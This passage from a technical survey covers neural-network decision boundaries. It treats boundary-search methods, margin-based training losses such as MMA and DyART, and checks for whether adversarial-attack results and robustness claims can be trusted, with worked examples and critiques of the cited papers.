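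Convergence isn't guaranteed, however. The length of a step is |m|/‖∇m‖, so steps can be very long where the margin is nearly flat. Atzmon and colleagues report that the method usually finds the boundary of a neural network, but sometimes far from the starting point. They keep the points that don't reach the boundary and record the margin at each one. For robust networks, they instead search along the direction of a successful attack with the false position method, which uses the scores at both ends of an interval to estimate where the boundary lies.

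### Bracketing the boundary with adversarial pairs

Some uses need only pairs of points on opposite sides of the boundary. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs to explain individual predictions. It adds small random noise to an input to make 150 nearby points. An attack starts from each of these and finds a point with a different predicted class, and a second attack starts from that point and returns to the original class. A linear classifier trained on all the pairs then approximates the nearby boundary, and its weights show which features matter most.

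With more than two classes, the return attack has to target the original class, since it could otherwise end in a third one. The two points in a pair are not necessarily close together. Two of the four attacks that Khadka and colleagues tried raise their distance limit by 0.1 at a time until they succeed, so they can end well past the boundary. Bisection between the two points would narrow the gap between them.

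The method was tested on six tabular datasets, with three networks for each. R², which is 1 for a perfect match, was used to measure how well the linear model matched the network's probabilities. The average R² was 0.906 with projected gradient descent as the attack and 0.612 for the best baseline. LIME, a widely used method that samples random points around the input, averaged 0.502. Each method was scored on points drawn by its own sampling procedure, so these averages are hard to compare, and the baselines may have faced a harder test.

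Khadka and colleagues also measured how much the five most important features overlapped before and after a small change to the input. Their four versions had average Jaccard indices of 0.901 to 0.932, where 1 means identical lists. One baseline averaged 0.903, slightly more than their lowest version, although they say that all four beat the baselines. The fastest version took 0.12 to 0.48 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.11 to 0.21 for LIME.

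### Measuring the boundary in many directions

The nearest boundary point doesn't show whether the boundary is close in only one direction or in many. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, investigated this by finding a series of perpendicular perturbations for each image. In the sign convention used for m, each perturbation approximately solves

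minimise 1/L_CE(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖ subject to m(x + δ) < 0

where L_CE is the cross-entropy loss for the correct class. Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1, and δ has to be perpendicular to all earlier perturbations of the same image.

Here κ is a penalty weight chosen by binary search, not Carlini and Wagner's confidence parameter, which has the opposite effect. If the input in the example starts at the origin and only x₂ can change, the solution with κ = 3 is at x₂ = 0.61, well inside C's region. With κ = 5, the distance term dominates, and the margin constraint stops the input at the boundary.

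Paiton and colleagues used a general-purpose solver to find 50 perturbations for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images (ten per class). The first perturbation leads to the nearest boundary point that the solver could find, and each later one leads to the nearest it could find in a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. They point out that some earlier studies chose perpendicular directions and then clipped the pixels, which changes the directions. When they repeated two such procedures on 100 MNIST images, no two directions remained exactly perpendicular.

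The next table shows how many of the 100 images a ResNet-50 misclassified within a given L2 distance along the first and tenth directions. The counts follow from accuracies in the paper's appendix.

| L2 distance | Ordinary training, first | Ordinary training, tenth | Adversarial training, first | Adversarial training, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
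| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

With ordinary training, every image had at least ten perpendicular directions that led to an error within a distance of 0.5. Adversarial training moved the boundary much further away. (The paper's abstract says that it reduces the distance, but the results show the opposite.)

To see what happens between these directions, Paiton and colleagues sampled 100 random combinations of them and located the boundary along each by bisection. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly as they included more directions, and most of the growth came from the first few. This is good evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or lie behind narrow spikes in the boundary. However, they excluded boundary points with invalid pixel values, which made up as much as 60% of the samples for the ordinary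 network. This probably removed many of the longer distances. They also used only 50 deliberately chosen directions, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions.

#### Curvature and neighbouring classes

The principal curvatures at a boundary point measure how much the boundary bends along a set of perpendicular directions that includes the most and least curved ones. They all equal 1/r for a sphere of radius r and zero for a flat surface. Paiton and colleagues calculated them for 50 of the images, at boundary points along ten directions for each image. The calculation required second derivatives, so they trained networks with smooth activation functions.

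At every boundary point, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially within the directions the search found. Curvature and distance depended much more on the training method than on whether the network was a ResNet-50 or a larger WideResNet, though the curvature check on the WideResNet used only ten images.

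They also claim, based on tests on spheres, that earlier curvature formulas were wrong, often by orders of magnitude. This is too harsh on one of the two formulas they tested. Its average error on a sphere of radius r in n dimensions is 1/(nr), exactly what one extra curvature of zero would cause if the others were correct. The other formula, as they print it, doesn't normalise the gradient. Its errors were far larger for spheres of radius 1 and 10, but smaller for a radius of 0.1.

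With adversarial training, the 50 boundary points around an image also involved a more varied mix of wrong classes for eight of the ten original classes on the ResNet-50 and six of the ten on the WideResNet. A search that follows only one wrong class would therefore tend to miss more of the nearby boundary on adversarially trained networks.

### Estimating the boundary's volume

In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) estimate how much decision boundary a region contains. This "volume" is a length when inputs have two coordinates and an area when they have three. They use Hermann Weyl's 1939 formula, which implies that a thin layer around a surface has a volume nearly proportional to the surface's area. One can therefore estimate the boundary's volume by sampling random inputs and counting how many are within a small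 distance of the boundary.

Suppose both coordinates in the example lie between 0 and 2. A then shares a boundary of length 0.5 with B and one of length 1 with C. The inputs within an L∞ distance of 0.05 of A's boundary form a layer 0.1 thick with an area of 0.15, or 3.75% of the square. Dividing the area by the thickness gives the correct total length, 1.5.

For a neural network, Burfitt and colleagues check whether an input is near the boundary by taking a single step along the signs of the cross-entropy gradient. If the predicted class changes, the boundary is within the length of the step. If it doesn't, the step may have missed a nearby boundary, so the method tends to undercount inputs near the boundary. In networks trained well past their best test loss, they found many zero gradients far from the training data, and they advise using another attack in that case.

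One proposal is to measure the boundary's volume in three regions: the whole input space, the surroundings of the training data, and the surroundings of points near the boundary between training classes. In experiments on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, convolutional networks with smaller boundaries were more accurate, but for fully connected networks the relationship varied between datasets.

### A boundary for language models

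A language model produces text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. If every possible output counts as a class, the number of classes is enormous. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, calculate that a Qwen-3 model with 8 billion parameters has about 10¹⁶⁹'⁷⁹⁰ possible outputs. They define the boundary as the set of prompts for which the two likeliest outputs are equally likely, and measure closeness to it by

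Φ(x) = (log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₂ | x))²

where y₁ and y₂ are the two likeliest outputs for prompt x. The "decision potential surface" consists of the values of Φ over all prompts, and the boundary is the set where Φ is zero. Φ is the squared target loss with τ = 0, except that it compares the two leading outputs instead of a correct one with its rival. It is positive on both sides, so its sign can't guide a bisection. Prompts are also discrete, so there may be no prompt with an exact tie.

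There are too many possible outputs to list, so Liang and colleagues sample K of them from the model and compare the two most likely in the sample. The result is exact if the sample contains the true top two. For example, if four outputs have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the true Φ is 0.26, but a sample that includes the first and third outputs and misses the second gives 1.45. With K = 10, the chance of missing the second output is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

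Long outputs are much harder to handle because each one has a tiny probability. If the second most likely output has a probability of one in a million, then under Liang and colleagues' condition, finding both it and the top output with 95% confidence requires about 3.7 million samples. They suggest considering one token at a time instead. The number of classes is then only the size of the vocabulary, and one can calculate the gap exactly if the model's logits are available.

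In their experiments, the estimates settled as K rose to 20,000, and with K = 10,000 the error was below 64 with 90% confidence. This is a loose bound, because if the true Φ is 0, an estimate of 64 means that the most likely output in the sample is about 3,000 (e⁸) times as likely as the second. They also measured these errors against their estimate at K = 20,000, which could have missed the most likely outputs too.

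Liang and colleagues used the method to map Φ for harmful prompts and found that models trained to refuse such prompts had a flatter surface with broad areas of low values. The definition treats two refusals that differ by one word as different classes, and these could be the two most likely outputs where Φ is low. A low value therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is about as likely to comply as to refuse.

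### Which parts of the boundary the samples represent

Even accurate boundary points can be a poor sample of the whole boundary. Suppose the starting points in the example are spread evenly over A's region, with coordinates between 0 and 2. The edge with B makes up one third of A's boundary, but Newton-type projection, which follows the strongest rival, sends two thirds of the points there. A search for the nearest boundary point sends only a quarter to that edge, mostly to places far from the corner, because the edge with C is further away there.

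DeepDIG and plain bisection between training images favour the parts of the boundary between the two chosen classes. They lose points where a third class lies between them, so they are likely to miss places where several classes meet. Khadka and colleagues' pairs cover only the boundary near one input, which is the part needed to explain a single prediction.

Counting random points in a thin layer around the boundary weights all parts of it more equally, but the result depends on the region sampled. Most possible images look like noise, and the boundary there may have little to do with how a network handles photographs. The parts nearest to real images are more relevant for studying adversarial examples, even though they are not typical of the whole boundary.

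The choice of sample points can affect how curved the boundary appears. Paiton and colleagues found that, on the same networks, the boundary was more curved at points between a test image and its adversarial example than at points between two test images. Sampling only between pairs of test images would therefore have underestimated the boundary's curvature where attacks cross it.

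## Training classifiers with margin losses

In training, an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over many labelled examples. The inputs stay fixed, unlike in a search for adversarial examples, which changes the input to a fixed classifier. A margin loss for training is high where the margin m is small, so reducing the loss raises the margin.

### Hinge losses for many classes

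The best-known margin losses come from support vector machines, which are classifiers that leave as wide a gap as possible between classes. Their hinge loss is the amount by which the margin falls short of a required value, γ (gamma), or zero if it doesn't fall short. There are two common versions for more than two classes:

- Crammer and Singer (2001) compare the correct class only with its strongest rival: max(0, γ − m).
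- Weston and Watkins (1999) add up the shortfalls against all the rivals: Σ_{j≠y} max(0, γ − (z_y − z_j)).

The squared hinge loss squares each shortfall. At the origin of the three-class example, the logits are 3, 1 and 0, so A leads B by 2 and C by 3. With a required margin of 3, the shortfalls are 1 and 0, and all four losses equal 1. The losses differ when A leads both B and C by less than 3, as the other two rows show.

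| Input | Logits of A, B, C | Shortfalls against B, C | Crammer–Singer | Weston–Watkins | Crammer–Singer, squared | Weston–Watkins, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 3, 1.6, 2.4 | 1.6, 2.4 | 2.4 | 4 | 5.76 | 8.32 |
| (0, 0.6) | 3, 1, 3.6 | 1, 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 12.96 | 13.96 |

The Crammer–Singer loss lowers only the highest wrong-class logit, while the Weston–Watkins loss lowers every wrong-class logit that violates the margin. Squaring the margin shortfall makes the gradient proportional to it, so badly misclassified examples, including those with wrong labels, have more influence. With or without squaring, both losses are zero once an example has the required margin, whereas cross-entropy keeps decreasing as the margin grows.

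### Does minimising the loss give the best classifier?

A loss is consistent if, with unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, minimising its expected value gives the prediction with the fewest errors at every input. Suppose an input belongs to A 40% of the time, to B 35% and to C 25%, so the best prediction is A. The table gives the expected losses for three sets of logits, again with γ = 3.

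| Logits of A, B, C | Crammer–Singer | Weston–Watkins |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| 3, 3, 0 | 3.75 | 5.25 |

The expected Crammer–Singer loss is lowest when all three classes tie, so minimizing it does not favor A. If A leads both rivals by t, with t no greater than γ, the expected loss is γ + t(1 − 2p_A), where p_A is A's true probability. A lead therefore lowers the expected loss only if A is correct more than half the time. Squaring the loss doesn't change this, which agrees with Tewari and Bartlett's result that no convex loss based on the smallest gap alone is consistent.

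Minimizing the Weston–Watkins loss rules out C but leaves A and B tied. With three classes, this happens whenever no class has a probability above one half and the second most likely class has a probability above one third. Squaring each shortfall breaks the tie in this example, moving the minimum to logits of about 0.69 for A, 0.50 for B and 0 for C. The squared loss has no kink where a shortfall reaches zero, so at any tie between A and B, slightly raising A's logit and lowering B's by the same amount reduces the expected loss. Cross-entropy is consistent too, since its minimum reproduces the true probabilities.

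Inconsistency matters most for ambiguous inputs. Most photographs in the usual test sets have one obvious class with a probability well above one half, and in the three-class case, minimising either hinge loss selects that class. Consistency concerns only errors on unperturbed inputs, so a classifier trained with a consistent loss can still have a decision boundary very close to the data.

### Why larger logit margins may not move the boundary

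Like cross-entropy, a hinge loss can fall because the logits grow, even if the boundary does not move. At the origin, multiplying all the logits by 1.5 reduces all four hinge losses to zero, but the boundary stays 0.5 away.

Support vector machines avoid this by penalising large weights. For a linear classifier with two classes, the gap in scores is w · x + b, and the L2 distance to the boundary is |w · x + b| / ‖w‖. If every training example must have a gap of at least 1, minimising ‖w‖ maximises the smallest distance from a training example to the boundary. In a deep network, the size of the weights doesn't determine how steeply the logits change with the input, so penalising large weights doesn't necessarily maximise this distance.

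### Training on the first-order estimate

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, replaced the gap in logits with the first-order estimate of the boundary distance. For a required distance D, the loss for rival j is

max(0, D − (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖_*)

and the total is either the sum or the maximum over the rivals. With D = 0.8, the loss at the origin is 0 for B and 0.3 for C, because the estimated distances are 1 and 0.5. The hinge losses penalised the gap with B, but this loss penalises the gap with C, whose boundary is closer. For a misclassified input the ratio is negative, so the loss includes the distance back to the boundary as well as D.

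The denominator makes this loss hard to train with because it contains the logits' gradients with respect to the input. The optimiser has to differentiate these gradients again with respect to the weights, which takes a lot of memory. Elsayed and colleagues therefore recalculated the denominator at each step but treated it as a constant when differentiating. On MNIST this made very little difference to accuracy. With this shortcut and others, training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy.

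However, this shortcut pushes the optimiser to inflate the logits, just as an ordinary hinge loss does. Multiplying all the logits by 1.01 doesn't change the true ratio, but if the denominator is held constant, C's estimated distance rises from 0.5 to 0.505.

Elsayed and colleagues also applied the loss to hidden layers, measuring how far a layer's output would have to move to change the prediction. Networks trained this way at several layers did better than those trained only on input distances. On CIFAR-10, the required distances were 5,000 to 20,000, but the average estimate at the input was about 100, so the loss there would rarely have reached zero.

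The new loss's benefits on ordinary tasks were clearest when labels were noisy or training images were scarce. With the full MNIST training set, the new loss and cross-entropy both reached 99.4% accuracy, and a hinge loss on the logits reached 99.2%. When 80% of the training labels were random, the L2 version reached 96.4%, compared with 93.9% for cross-entropy. With only 68 training images, the L∞ version was about 3.7 percentage points more accurate than cross-entropy.

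The paper's results under attack are now mainly of historical interest, because it appeared two years before AutoAttack and its strongest attacks only repeated a small step along the signs of the gradient. On MNIST, with a perturbation size of 0.1, the best margin-trained network kept 90% accuracy against adversarial examples made on another network, compared with 67% for a network trained with cross-entropy. On ImageNet, under a direct attack of the same size that took only one such step, the accuracies were 44% and 33%.

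### Max-Margin Adversarial training

Instead of estimating the distance from the slope at the original input, Ding and colleagues searched for the nearest boundary point and trained the network there. Their method, Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, is based on the objective

Σ_correct max(0, d_max − d) + β Σ_wrong (−log p_y)

where d is the boundary distance of a correctly classified example, d_max is the distance beyond which the method stops pushing, and β sets the weight of the misclassified examples.

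The distance d is the result of a search, so it isn't obvious how it responds to a change in the weights. Let x̂ be the nearest boundary point, where the margin is zero. If a small change in the weights raises the margin at x̂ by Δm, the boundary moves outwards by about Δm divided by the margin's slope there. With θ for the weights, this gives

∇_θ d = ∇_θ m(x̂) / ‖∇_x m(x̂)‖_*

Ding and colleagues derived an equivalent gradient for smooth norms and networks. They also proved, under weaker conditions that cover piecewise-linear networks, that raising the margin at the nearest boundary point increases the distance to the boundary. Xu and colleagues later derived the simpler formula above, which also covers the L∞ norm.

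We can check the formula in the example. If C's logit is w·x₂, with w = 6, the boundary is at x₂ = 3/w = 0.5. At that point, the margin changes by −0.5 per unit of w and its slope has size 6, so the formula gives −0.5/6, or about −0.083. Differentiating 3/w directly gives −3/36, the same value. Inflating the logits does not help here, because the margin at x̂ is zero and stays zero when scaled.

For each batch of training examples, MMA works as follows:

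1. Separate the examples that the network classifies correctly from those it gets wrong.
2. For each correct example, run projected gradient descent, then use bisection along the resulting direction to find the boundary.
3. Keep the boundary points that are closer than d_max.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the cross-entropy at these points and at the original examples.

Reducing the cross-entropy at a point also raises the soft margin there, so the last step doesn't need the unstable gradients of the logit margin. Training on only the boundary points and the misclassified examples flattened the loss around the inputs so much that the search for nearby boundary points became less effective. Including the original version of every example made the loss steeper again.

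#### Fixed and adaptive perturbation sizes

Ordinary adversarial training uses the same perturbation limit, ε, for every example. Ding and colleagues proved that with the logit margin as the loss, an update that reduces the adversarial loss increases an example's distance from the decision boundary if ε equals that distance. If ε is smaller, the update increases a lower bound on the distance. If ε is larger, it increases only an upper bound, so the distance can shrink.

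Of 500 CIFAR-10 training images, 37.8% were still within 0.05 of the decision boundary after training with a fixed L2 perturbation limit of 2.5, compared with 20.4% after MMA training. Fixed-limit training had moved the boundary further from images that were already easy but had done little to move it away from most of the difficult ones.

The next table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under L∞ attacks. The attacks combined repeated projected gradient descent with adversarial examples made on the other networks in the study.

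| Training | No attack | Limit 8/255 | Limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ε = 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| Fixed ε = 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
| Fixed ε = 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% |
| ε growing from 0 to 24/255 | 58.36% | 41.13% | 23.76% |
| MMA, d_max = 12/255 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% |

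Training with a fixed ε of 24/255 failed completely, while MMA worked even with d_max set to 32/255, so MMA is much less sensitive to its main setting. Fixed-limit training did work when ε was increased gradually, as the theory predicts, because the limit then starts below most distances. At 8/255, TRADES gave better protection than MMA, by almost 6 points.

### Controlling how the boundary moves

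A change in the weights that moves the boundary away from one image can move it closer to another. To measure this, Xu and colleagues defined the boundary's speed relative to an image as the rate at which the image's distance to the boundary changes during training. The speed is the gradient formula for d multiplied by the rate of change of the weights, and it is negative when the boundary is approaching the image.

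They took two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, applied one step of adversarial training to each, and calculated the speeds for the same batch of images. Among correctly classified images within 8/255 of the boundary, 28.8% had a negative speed in one network and 29.4% in the other. Adversarial training was making these images more vulnerable even though the networks were being trained on them.

Their alternative, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), adds a loss to cross-entropy for each correctly classified image:

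h(d) = exp(−αd)/α if d < r₀, and 0 otherwise

The loss falls more steeply at small distances, so when images call for conflicting updates, those closest to the boundary should have more influence. Among images within 4/255 of the boundary, DyART reduced the share with negative speed from 29.2% to 15.3% on a network that had previously received only ordinary training. But with the CIFAR-10 settings, α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255, an image on the boundary gets only about 1.2 times the weight of one just inside the cut-off. The cut-off, or the division by the slope in the gradient formula, may therefore matter more than the exponential.

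DyART finds the nearest point on a "soft" boundary, where the soft margin is zero, so that the computation in each search step doesn't grow with the number of classes. It adds a setting, β, to control the smoothing, and the rivals' term becomes (1/β) log Σ_{j≠y} exp(βz_j). The soft boundary is never further from the image than the true one, and with β = 5 the two nearly coincide in the example. At (0, 0.5), on the true boundary, the soft margin is about −0.00001, compared with −0.13 for β = 1. Since only correctly classified images have a distance to increase, training starts with ten passes through the data using cross-entropy alone.

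The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for one network design on CIFAR-10. MAIL gives more weight to adversarial examples with small margins, which it measures from the network's outputs rather than by distance. The version in the table builds on TRADES.

| Training | No attack | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 | Limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
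| TRADES | 82.92% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
| MAIL-TRADES | 83.96% | 69.11% | 50.14% | 16.98% |
| MMA | 83.22% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 13.78% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 20.79% |

MMA did worse than ordinary adversarial training at every limit, so training on the nearest boundary points isn't enough by itself. Xu and colleagues note that MMA omits the slope in the denominator when it combines examples. DyART includes it and is 2.6 points more accurate than TRADES without an attack, but only 0.41 points more accurate at 8/255. Extra images from a generative model made a much larger difference, raising DyART's accuracy to 63.89% at 8/255 and 93.69% without an attack.

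### Simple and complex strategies compared

*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) tested which parts of DyART help by adding them to the simpler loss from Elsayed and colleagues. The simpler loss considered only the strongest rival class and only distances at the input. All the networks were VGG-16s, a fairly small design, trained on CIFAR-10. The table lists the networks that did best against APGD-CE, Croce and Hein's automatic search with cross-entropy, with an L∞ limit of 8/255.

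| Training | No attack | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple distance loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With initial ordinary training | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With initial ordinary training and exponential loss | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| With a search for the nearest boundary point | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| With that search and the soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
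| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

Under APGD-CE, the best of the simple variants looks much more robust than DyART, but under AutoAttack it has almost no robustness. Only DyART's accuracy is nearly the same under both. The paper nevertheless concludes that starting with ordinary training and using the exponential loss improve robustness. The AutoAttack results don't support this, because AutoAttack found adversarial examples for nearly all the images on which APGD-CE had failed.

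Inflated logits are a likely explanation. The simple loss treats its denominator as a constant, so larger logits reduce the loss, and they also make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, which disables APGD-CE. The paper didn't test this explanation, but it attributes DyART's success to a more accurate gradient of the distance with respect to the weights. That is plausible, although no variant added only the accurate gradient to the simple loss. The comparison also left out the weight averaging and extra data that Xu and colleagues used, so its 33.24% doesn't contradict their higher figures.

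### Margins that grow without a margin loss

Ordinary training also enlarges margins, even though the loss doesn't include a required margin or distance. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) studied networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the outputs by c^L. One example is an L-layer network without constant terms that uses the ReLU function, max(u, 0). With two layers, doubling all the weights quadruples the logits.

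To remove this effect of scale, they divide the smallest margin in the training set by ‖θ‖^L, where ‖θ‖ is the L2 norm of all the weights. They prove that once the training loss is low enough that the network classifies every training example correctly, a smoothed version of this normalised margin never decreases. The smoothed and exact versions converge to the same limit. The proof covers losses such as cross-entropy, but for ReLU networks it applies only to gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

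The direction of the weights approaches a solution of the first-order conditions for this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to a margin of at least 1 on every training example

These conditions guarantee the largest possible normalised margin for a linear classifier but not for a deep network, where training can end at a solution with a smaller margin. The theory also explains why logits keep growing. With a constant step size, ‖θ‖^L and the unnormalised margin both grow in proportion to the logarithm of the training time.

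In an MNIST experiment with a constant step size, the normalised margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. Increasing the step size as the loss fell raised the margin to about 0.0012. Lyu and Li also saw L2 boundary distances increase on both training and test images. The theory doesn't guarantee this increase, because the normalised margin divided by a Lipschitz constant is only a lower bound on the distance, so the distance can shrink while the bound rises. Other researchers have constructed cases in which training leads to a solution of the first-order conditions that has a smaller boundary distance than the best available solution.

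### How slowly the boundary reaches its best position

Even where training leads to the best boundary, it can take extremely long to get there. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved this for a network with one input, two neurons and the output

max(w₁x + b₁, 0) − max(w₂x + b₂, 0)

The training set has a negative example at x = −1 and a positive example at x = 1. The best boundary is at x = 0, a distance of 1 from both. The proof assumes an exponential loss, a fixed step size η of at most 0.5, and initial weights that classify both examples correctly with a loss below 0.5. For almost all such initial weights, the distance from the boundary to the nearer example after t steps is less than 1 by an amount proportional to 1/ln(t).

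The reason is visible in the formula for the boundary's position. Each neuron eventually responds to only one of the examples, and the boundary is then at

x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the initial weights and is almost never zero. The denominator grows only as fast as ln(t), because each update gets smaller as the loss falls. If the numerator approaches 1, the denominator must reach about 100 to bring the boundary within 0.01 of its best position. Under the update rules, this takes more than 10⁴⁰ steps with a step size of 0.05.

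A common initialisation sets b₁ and b₂ to zero, which puts the boundary at x = 0, the best position, as soon as the weights have the right signs. Training then moves the boundary away, and it returns very slowly. Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 trials with this initialisation, and 2,368 learned to classify both examples. The numerator's limit was at least 1 in about 10% of these successful trials.

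Slow convergence can still give most of the achievable robustness. Suppose the initial weights are w₁ = 2.5 and w₂ = −0.5, which give a limit of 1. After 200,000 steps of size 0.05, the boundary is about 0.09 from its best position, so the smaller distance is already 91% of the maximum. The slow part is roughly the last tenth of the distance. The paper also proves a minimum shortfall for finite times, under particular starting conditions. This minimum is about 2.4% when it first applies and then shrinks, although the actual shortfall can be much larger. Smorodinsky and colleagues consider faster convergence in larger networks highly unlikely, but they don't prove it.

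Faster methods exist for linear classifiers. One scales the step size according to the loss and shrinks the shortfall at a rate of 1/t, and another shrinks it exponentially. It is unclear whether these methods reach the same boundary in nonlinear networks, where very large steps can also leave ReLU neurons permanently inactive.

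## Checking that a search result can be trusted

If a search for an adversarial example returns a misclassified input, anyone can check it by running the classifier on it. A search that finds nothing is much harder to check, because it may have missed an adversarial example within the perturbation limit.

### Checking a misclassified input

1. Save the input in the format of real use, load it again, and recompute the predicted class at the precision of real use.
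2. Confirm that the loaded input is valid, and measure the perturbation again.
3. Report its length as an upper bound on the boundary distance.
4. Bisect back towards the original input to look for a shorter perturbation, then repeat the first two checks on the result.

The first check matters because rounding pixel values for an image file can move a point that barely crossed the boundary back to the other side. Suppose a search in the three-class example ends at (0, 0.501), where the margin is −0.006 and the classifier predicts C. On the file's 0–255 scale, x₂ is 127.755. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives 128, which is still on C's side. Some software drops the fraction instead, which gives 127, or about 0.498 on the original scale. The margin there is 0.012, and the classifier predicts A again.

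Rounding to the nearest whole number changes each pixel by at most 1/510, so it can raise the margin by at most about ‖∇m‖₁/510, or 0.012 towards C. Dropping the fraction instead doubles this bound. In a real image many of the rounding errors cancel, so a lead smaller than the bound often remains. Lower numerical precision can also turn a narrow lead into a tie, and different processors can assign different classes to an input this close to the boundary.

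If a classifier uses random numbers, a single wrong prediction is weak evidence that the search has found an adversarial example. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen published defences and found all of them weaker than reported. One of the defended classifiers misclassified unperturbed test images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit an image until the classifier got it wrong. For a classifier like this, one should run both the original and the changed input many times and compare the error rates.

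A valid input has every pixel in range and a perturbation within the stated limit. Rounding pixel values when saving an image can break that limit. For example, a change of 0.031, a common L∞ limit, is about 7.9 on the file's 0–255 scale and rounds to 8, or 0.0314, which is over the limit. The perturbation must also leave the true class unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues doubted a defence that claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 changed pixels, because earlier work had found that changing 25 could be enough to alter how people read a digit. Their attack on the defence needed a median of 14.8 changed pixels.

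Bisection often shortens the perturbation that a search returns, but only a guaranteed lower bound can rule out an even shorter one. For example, if a search returns (0.3, 0.6), at an L2 distance of 0.671, bisection towards the origin ends just past (0.25, 0.5), at 0.559. This is still more than the true distance of 0.5, because bisection shortens a perturbation without correcting its direction. The new input is also much closer to the boundary, so rounding is more likely to move it back across.

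### Failed searches that look like robustness

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six ways a gradient search can fail, each with a sign that software can detect. The last row of the table covers the wrong rival, which is not one of the six.

| What went wrong | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing | It is zero, or computing it returns an error | Replace the faulty layer's derivative with an approximation |
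| The gradient is misleading | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average over many random perturbations |
| The search returns its last point | An earlier point was misclassified | Keep the best point |
| The search stops too early | At least 1% of the total fall in the loss came in the last ten steps | Use more steps or larger ones |
| The search attacks a simplified copy | The result fools the copy but not the real classifier | Attack the whole system |
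| The search gets stuck | It fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |
| The search follows the wrong rival | A run against another class succeeds | Attack each rival separately |

Pintor and colleagues found that the projected gradient descent code in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) mistakenly returned the last point.

In several defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied, the other failures made accuracy under attack look much higher than it was. One defence combined several networks, and its code applied a sigmoid, a logarithm, softmax and another logarithm in a row, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Its reported accuracy was nearly 40% with an L∞ limit of 0.5. That figure should have been a warning, because such a limit lets an attacker turn every picture the same shade of grey, and the classifier can then be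 right about only one class. With a limit of 0.031, the reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57%. Removing the sigmoid and one logarithm and switching to Carlini and Wagner's margin loss cut it to below 20%. Running the attack separately against each rival class, with five starts each, brought it below 5%.

A second defence kept only the largest outputs in each layer and set the rest to zero. It had gradients, but they described only a tiny neighbourhood of the input. The margin jumped repeatedly along a random direction, even though the plotted perturbations changed the input by at most 0.1%. An attack that estimated the average slope from 20,000 random perturbations at each step cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. Adversarial training without the defence would have given better protection.

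A third defence had a reported accuracy of 48.4% at an L∞ limit of 0.01, but most of this apparent robustness came from testing with too few steps. The original tests used ten steps, each a tenth of the limit, which is barely enough to get from the original image to the edge of the allowed region. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%. Using 50 steps lowered it to 20% and 250 steps to 10%, after which more steps made no difference. Three runs per image gave 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves inwards, gave 5%, and repeating it gave 0%, so a search can converge and still miss errors that another method finds.

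Choosing the wrong rival class contributed to an overestimate of robustness for a defence that paired a classifier with one detector per class. Once the attack in the original paper had fooled the classifier, it raised the highest detector score among the wrong classes. Only the detector for the predicted class mattered, but the attack could be raising the score of a different one. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time, raising both the classifier and detector scores for that class, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%.

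None of Pintor and colleagues' six signs would reveal the wrong rival in the three-class example. The margin search that ends at (0.6, 0) has a usable gradient and a smooth loss, settles quickly, and without a limit would succeed by reaching B. Pintor and colleagues warn that a search with none of these signs may still be too weak.

### When the margin loss does far better than cross-entropy

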